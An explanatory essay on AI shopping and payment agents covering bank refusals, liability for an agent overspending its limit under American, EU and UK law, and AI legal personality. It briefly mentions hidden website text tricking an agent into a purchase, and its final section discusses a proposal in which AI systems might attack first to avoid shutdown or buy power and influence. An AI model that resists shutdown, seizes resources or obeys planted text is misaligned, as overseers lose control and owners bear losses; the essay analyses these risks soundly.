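The best test of whether banks refuse outside agents for safety or to limit competition would be how they treat one that has its own credential, a daily cap of $100 and a customer who approves each transfer with a fingerprint. Most of the safety objections would no longer apply. If banks let their own agents move money under these conditions but refused equally secure outside ones, limiting competition would be the more likely motive. Schwab's plan for read-only connections doesn't settle the question, because a cautious company would probably start with read-only access too.

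### The power to decide who may transact

The concentration that makes payments easy to control also makes a wrongful refusal hard to escape. Suppose an agent can pay through any of five companies, and each company wrongly refuses 1% of harmless agents and correctly refuses 90% of dangerous ones. The outcome depends on whether they decide separately or use one shared list:

| How the five companies decide | Harmless agents refused everywhere | Dangerous agents refused everywhere |
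|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion | 59% |
| From one shared list | 1 in 100 | 90% |

A shared list would cause every company to refuse the same 10,000 out of a million harmless agents, but if companies decided independently, about two in five dangerous agents would find one willing to serve them. Real results would fall between these two cases, because companies use similar information and make some of the same mistakes. A shared list is easier to justify for agents that could do very serious damage than for those that might do minor harm, such as buying the wrong groceries.

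Governments and companies would also be tempted to misuse such a list. A government could press a handful of companies to refuse agents that work for its critics, and companies could favour agents made by their partners. Denton's two-tier system offers some protection, since the owner of a refused agent could still make payments by hand. That would be enough for someone buying running shoes, but not for a firm whose agents make 1,000 purchases a day.

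Other protections would have to come from the rules. Owners could have a right to written reasons and a quick appeal to someone outside the company, and emergency cut-offs could expire unless an authority renewed them. A bank or retailer that sells its own agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether a rival's agent is safe. The United States has few such protections so far. The Paypers reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, but private approval doesn't give customers a published rule to challenge.

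Refusing every outside agent could also weaken the control that Denton wants to preserve. An owner whose bank offers no safe way to let an agent pay might give the agent a stablecoin wallet, where nobody has to approve its payments. If banks offered limited access, more agents would pay through them, and the banks could monitor, cap and stop those payments.

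## Who is liable, and what the law requires

A bank that lets AI agents make payments needs to know who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a flight for up to $200, and it buys a $450 ticket. She has overspent by $250 if she can use the ticket, and has lost up to $450 if she can't. Who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid, and on whether her limit was recorded in the payment system or given only to the agent.

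Her easiest remedy comes from American airline rules rather than payment law. If she buys directly from an airline at least a week before departure, the airline must either let her cancel free of charge within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without payment. An agent that reports the price immediately could therefore save her the whole $450. If she finds out a week later, the legal questions are harder.

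She would struggle to argue that she never agreed to buy the ticket. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows programs, which it calls "electronic agents", to make contracts without a person reviewing them. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes get out of the contract, but here her own program made the mistake.

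### The $450 ticket under American payment rules

If the agent paid by debit card or from her bank account, the federal rule is Regulation E, which limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. The limit is $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, but America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* shows that her liability can become unlimited if she waits too long.

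The payment probably counts as authorised, in which case these limits don't help her. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers a consumer who lets someone else, such as a relative or co-worker, use their card. If that person exceeds the authority they were given, the consumer is "fully liable" unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If this rule applies to AI agents, she is liable for the whole $450 charge.

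The commentary refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, according to the text on Lexaris. An AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the user gave her card to the company running the agent, or that the agent was only a tool and she made the payment herself, and she loses either way. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm alert on Mondaq, calls disputes between users and banks "largely settled" for this reason. That seems right for simple overspending, though the rule was written for people and applies to software only by extension.

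Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. According to GovInfo's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), use is unauthorised only if the user has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that person may use the card. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder is liable when someone she trusted with the card uses it beyond what she allowed, but state law determines who has authority.

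In 1991, an appeals court decided a similar case involving a pilot. Towers World Airways had given him a card to buy fuel for a leased jet, but not for charter flights, and he charged $89,025.97 in connection with charters. The court held that this was not "unauthorized" use because the pilot had apparent authority (the opinion is available from Justia). The fuel sellers couldn't see Towers's private restriction, just as an airline can't see a $200 limit that a customer typed into a chat.

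An owner who pays her AI agent's card bill every month without complaint may find it harder to dispute later purchases of the same kind. Judge Rogers (2004), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, considered an architecture firm whose accounting manager had put personal spending on the company's American Express account. The court held that the firm gave the manager apparent authority by repeatedly paying the charges after receiving the statements, though not by failing to read them.

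The woman's case is even weaker if she takes the flight, because she has then benefited from the payment. A credit card gives her another possible argument, because she can dispute a purchase that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This would help if the airline cancelled the flight or sold the agent a different one, but not if it provided the $450 seat that the agent ordered.

She would have a much better case if her bank had issued the agent a card token with a $200 limit and then approved $450 by mistake. The bank could hardly claim it believed the agent had authority to spend more. A limit the bank can see therefore protects her before the payment, when the bank should refuse it, and afterwards in a dispute.

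The law is less settled on fraud than on overspending. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or password from the consumer by fraud. That fits a thief who tricks the agent into revealing a card number and then uses it. It fits less well if a thief uses hidden text on a website to get the agent to buy a worthless ticket, because the thief never obtains the card number. A bank could argue that the agent merely exceeded its authority, while the customer could argue that a criminal had in effect made the payment.

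Banks are trying to settle questions of liability by contract. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports on the bank's new terms, which are now in force. According to National Law Review, the terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. Under JPMorgan Chase's updated agreement, effective 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does.

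These terms add little to the federal commentary in the case of the $450 ticket. For payments caused by fraud, they may exceed what the law allows, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, doesn't let consumers waive their rights under it. A court could well refuse to enforce a clause that made a customer responsible for a thief's transfers.

Businesses have less protection than consumers. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts, so if our market-research firm's agent makes a bad bank transfer, state commercial law applies. According to Mondaq, the firm is generally bound even by an unauthorised payment if the bank acts in good faith and follows a commercially reasonable security procedure that both sides agreed on. The $50 cap still applies to the firm's credit card, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to a higher limit.

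If the agent paid with stablecoins from a wallet whose keys it held, there is no bank to ask for a refund. Rules for stablecoins held by a company are unclear. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed extending the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

### Claims against the company that provides the agent

If the bank won't pay, the woman can seek compensation from the company that supplied the agent. Mondaq says the real risk lies in this dispute, because payment law doesn't resolve it. She could sue for breach of contract if the company promised to respect her limit, but its terms of service may exclude most of its liability, and few people would go to court over $250.

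*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that a top enforcement attorney from the state also warned that terms of service might not fully protect agent makers from product liability claims. These statements were made at a banking conference and are not court decisions.

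Product liability is also an awkward basis for this claim, because American courts generally reserve it for injuries and damage to other property and leave purely financial losses to contract law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product, but it also doesn't cover purely financial losses. A product liability claim could therefore succeed if an agent wiped a customer's hard drive, but not if it overspent by $250.

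The federal government hasn't taken a clear position. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, later declined to say who should be responsible for a rogue agent's bank transfer.

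There is a good economic argument for making providers pay for clear mistakes, since they can fix the software and spread the cost over all their customers. If one purchase in 1,000 exceeds its limit by $250, covering every such loss costs an average of 25 cents per purchase. But a provider that paid without asking for evidence would attract customers who falsely claimed to have set a limit. Signed mandates would help because they record what the customer agreed to.

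Card networks already require some of this evidence. Mondaq reports that Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them, and keep records. A company that breaks these rules may have to pay the network a penalty, but following them doesn't prevent a customer from suing.

Even careful contracts can leave it unclear who is liable when an agent's purchase goes wrong. The purchase may involve an AI developer, an app, a wallet company, a bank and a merchant. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* warns that each may describe itself as a technical intermediary, so that "every contract points elsewhere". National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?* mentions that the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges and lawyers, is working on principles for civil liability for AI. Courts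 often follow the institute's work, but it isn't law.

### The same ticket in the European Union and Britain

Under the EU's current law, the Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must show that someone authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it.

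PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must confirm her identity with two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, something she has, and something she is. For example, she could use a password and a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the authentication must also be linked to the exact amount and the recipient.

If a European customer uses her phone to approve a $450 payment to an airline, the payment is authorised, even if she had told the agent to spend no more than $200. If she instead approves "a flight for up to $200" on Monday and the agent chooses an airline on Tuesday, her approval can't serve as strong authentication for an ordinary payment that she initiates, because it named neither the recipient nor the exact price. Sharing her password and security codes with the agent might get the payment through, but the bank could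 call that gross negligence and make her bear the whole loss.

Merchants can avoid authenticating each payment by charging the customer under a mandate that she approved earlier. The Bundesbank compares an agent's limits to the mandate for a direct debit. PSD2 gives the customer eight weeks to reclaim a payment initiated by a merchant if she hadn't agreed to the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A customer who told her agent to spend $200 and was charged $450 seems to have a strong case for a refund. The bank might reply that the payment mandate had no $200 limit, and that her private instructions to the agent don't count.

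Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 came from the same directive and work in much the same way. They require consent to the payment or to a series of payments that includes it, and normally limit a customer's loss from a stolen card to £35. If her agreement with the bank capped the agent at the equivalent of $200, the ticket falls outside her consent. If the cap existed only in her chat with the agent, the result is uncertain and could depend on whether a court thinks she consented through the agent.

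British law may also treat agent providers differently depending on what they do. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that no UK regulations deal specifically with agents' payments. A service that only stores card details and passes them to merchants may not need authorisation, while one that starts payments or holds customers' money might. The difference matters to the woman because a licensed company that starts payments must compensate her bank if the company was responsible for an unauthorised payment.

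The Bundesbank lists unclear liability among the risks of payments made by agents. Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor, made a similar point about Britain, where she said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Pinsent Masons. European customers probably have better arguments about the $450 ticket than American customers do, but these depend on how old rules should apply, and a court could reject them.

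### Binding rules, guidance and plans

Most of the relevant law reaches AI agents only through the people and companies around them:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | How it reaches AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulations E and Z | Binding | By extending rules about people who use someone else's card |
| US GENIUS Act | Enacted; takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest | Through duties on stablecoin issuers |
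| EU PSD2 and UK Payment Services Regulations | Binding | By extending rules on consent |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Provisional agreement in November 2025; its new duties do not apply yet | Through duties on payment companies |
| FCA statement of November 2026 | Guidance on existing rules | Names AI agents |
| FCA framework for agentic finance | Planned | Names AI agents |
| FATF standards | International standards that countries put into their own law | Through duties on financial and cryptocurrency firms |

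The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, regulates companies that issue stablecoins for payments in the United States. Issuers must hold safe reserves worth at least as much as their tokens, follow anti-money-laundering rules, and be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. The act mentions AI as a way to detect financial crime, not as a user of stablecoins. An agent that receives tokens from a customer normally has no account with the issuer, so the issuer can comply with the act without learning who runs the agent.

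Regulators are still working out the details. Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has finalised its stablecoin rule. The same quarterly review lists a scam warning from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, but no final FinCEN rule under the act. Neither the act nor the OCC's powers over issuers give the woman a way to recover $250 from an airline or an AI company.

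The EU's Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. Negotiators agreed on it in November 2025, but its new duties apply only after a long transition, so PSD2 still determines who pays for the ticket. The European Commission proposed the regulation in 2023, before shopping agents were on the market, and its main new protections deal with fraud.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been more specific about agents. On 19 October 2026, it announced that it would work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agentic finance. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* says the framework would cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability, and how agents carry out transactions. The framework overlaps with the know-your-agent proposals in the government's adoption plan, but nobody has to comply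 with it yet.

The FCA also wants firms to report serious AI failures and near misses. A near miss might be an agent's attempt to buy a $4,500 ticket that a bank's limit blocked. These reports could help show how often agents exceed their instructions, which is otherwise hard to find out because customers have no loss to complain about when a limit works.

The good and poor practices that the FCA published on the same day create no new duties, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The regulator isn't asking for new powers yet either. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the priority was to use existing powers fully. The UK government's plan also records strong industry support for technology-neutral rules over new ones written for AI.

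The FCA issued its more detailed statement on 24 November, setting out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Some agents may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they gain new functions.

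Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains household spending and later starts recommending loans. Those recommendations could make its provider a credit broker, which needs authorisation. According to the same article, a bank must still meet its own duties when it relies on another company's agent.

Other British regulators say existing consumer law covers agents too. In October, three of them and the FCA published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), and in November they wrote to ministers. Meta changed the consumer terms for Muse after talks with the competition authority. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports the regulators' view that businesses remain responsible for what their agents do. That view clearly covers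 an airline's own sales agent, but it is less helpful when the customer's agent made the mistake.

It is also unclear whether banks must allow agents to make payments for customers. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, and Freshfields asks whether this could oblige them to accommodate customers who want autonomous payments, possibly including payments in stablecoins. A bank could argue that blocking unsafe agents is itself a good outcome. Merchants are unsure which technical standards to adopt. In a survey for The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, 39% of respondents cited this as a barrier to preparing for agents, more than cited any other.

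The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering, which countries turn into law. These require cryptocurrency exchanges, and companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers, to identify their customers and to pass on details of the sender and recipient for larger transfers. An agent that buys things for its owner doesn't count as such a company just because it has a wallet, but someone who runs agents to move other people's money might. Legal 500's advice that payment firms watch their "agents", given after a FATF report in September, refers to people and companies that act for those firms, not AI.

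China's central bank published a five-year plan in August 2026 that promotes the digital yuan and stronger controls on money laundering. Legal 500's summary of the plan mentions no rule on payments by AI agents. India's central bank has generally required two authentication factors for digital payments since April 2026. India's payments corporation, the payment firm Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot in October 2025 that lets people buy through ChatGPT using money they have set aside in advance. The pilot shows that agents can pay under India's ordinary payment rules, though these rules give them less freedom than a self-custodied wallet does.

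### Why an agent can't own its wallet

In all these systems, the money an agent spends belongs to somebody else. Owning property, signing a contract in one's own name and being sued all require legal personality, which humans have from birth and companies have by statute. No major legal system gives it to AI. An agent therefore can't be a bank's customer, though it may be able to operate a customer's account.

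Even when an agent holds its own private keys, the money it controls belongs to its principal or operator. A thief who steals a key can likewise spend the bitcoin without owning it. If nobody knows who runs the agent, the money still doesn't become the agent's, but a court would have to work out who supplied or earned it, which could be very difficult.

At least three American states have passed laws against AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies. The laws already passed mostly confirm what courts would have decided anyway, but they stop judges and officials from gradually recognising AI as a person. Under these laws, a company can still let an AI system run its bank account.

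The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing company law offers a way round this. In his best-known version, a person creates a limited liability company (LLC) and transfers money to it. She signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. The company still owns the money and can sign contracts, but the program decides what the company does.

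Many states would dissolve such a company after about 90 days without a member. Bayern suggests ways to avoid this, such as two companies that own each other, but other scholars doubt that courts would accept them. Since 2021, Wyoming has offered a more conventional option by allowing an algorithm to manage certain LLCs, which still have members.

A company with no people in it would also have trouble opening a bank account. American banks generally have to identify an individual with significant responsibility for managing a company, and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. The company could instead hold stablecoins in a self-custodied wallet. It would legally own the money, but there might be nobody for a customer or the police to question.

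### Would property rights make AI systems safer?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes giving some future AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal covers systems that have long-term goals of their own and could seriously harm people, not today's shopping agents. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting these rights would make people safer, whereas most proposals treat an agent's lack of rights as a safeguard.

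Without these rights, they argue, humans and AI systems could be caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would have reason to shut down a system whose goals conflict with theirs, and the system would have reason to act first. Suppose each side gets 2 points if both hold back, 3 if it attacks alone, 0 if the other attacks alone, and 1 if both attack. Each side then gets one more point by attacking than by holding back, whatever the other does.

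Trade could change this. If contracts and property let the two sides trade, and trade adds 2 points for each side during peace, mutual restraint is worth 4 points to each. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein think contract rights are more effective than a bare right not to be shut down, because humans gain nothing from respecting the bare right but would lose the benefits of trade by starting a conflict.

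These invented numbers also illustrate two limits of the proposal. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 point instead of 0. Rights make peace possible, but each side must still believe that the other wants it. If an AI system became powerful enough to gain 5 points from a successful attack, trade worth 2 points would no longer be enough to prevent one.

An AI system that owned its earnings could keep money that now goes to its owner, buy more computing power and pay people to support its interests. Giving AI systems property rights might therefore keep the peace for some years while making them stronger. Salib and Goldstein can reply that people may still have something worth buying even if AI is better at everything, because an AI system gains by spending its limited time on what it does best. But people would then be relying on that gain to be larger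 than what the system could take by force.

Rights could also make it harder to hold people responsible. *Of, for, and by the people* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) warns that companies could use legal persons made of software to shield themselves from liability. After its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about fares, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay.

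If agents were legally responsible for their own mistakes, our traveller could sue hers for $250, but she would recover only $10 if that was all it had in its wallet. Salib and Goldstein are right that an AI system with property has something to lose, which could give it a reason to behave well. But its operator could keep the wallet nearly empty. Legislators could prevent this by requiring insurance or by keeping the operator liable as well. Either rule would protect the traveller whether or not her agent had rights.

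Property rights for AI systems would also affect the payment controls that Denton wants. Stablecoin issuers and banks can currently freeze an agent's money without considering the agent's interests, because only its human owner has a claim to the money. Governments can freeze companies' accounts too, but they need legal grounds, and an AI system with the right to own property could challenge a freeze in court.
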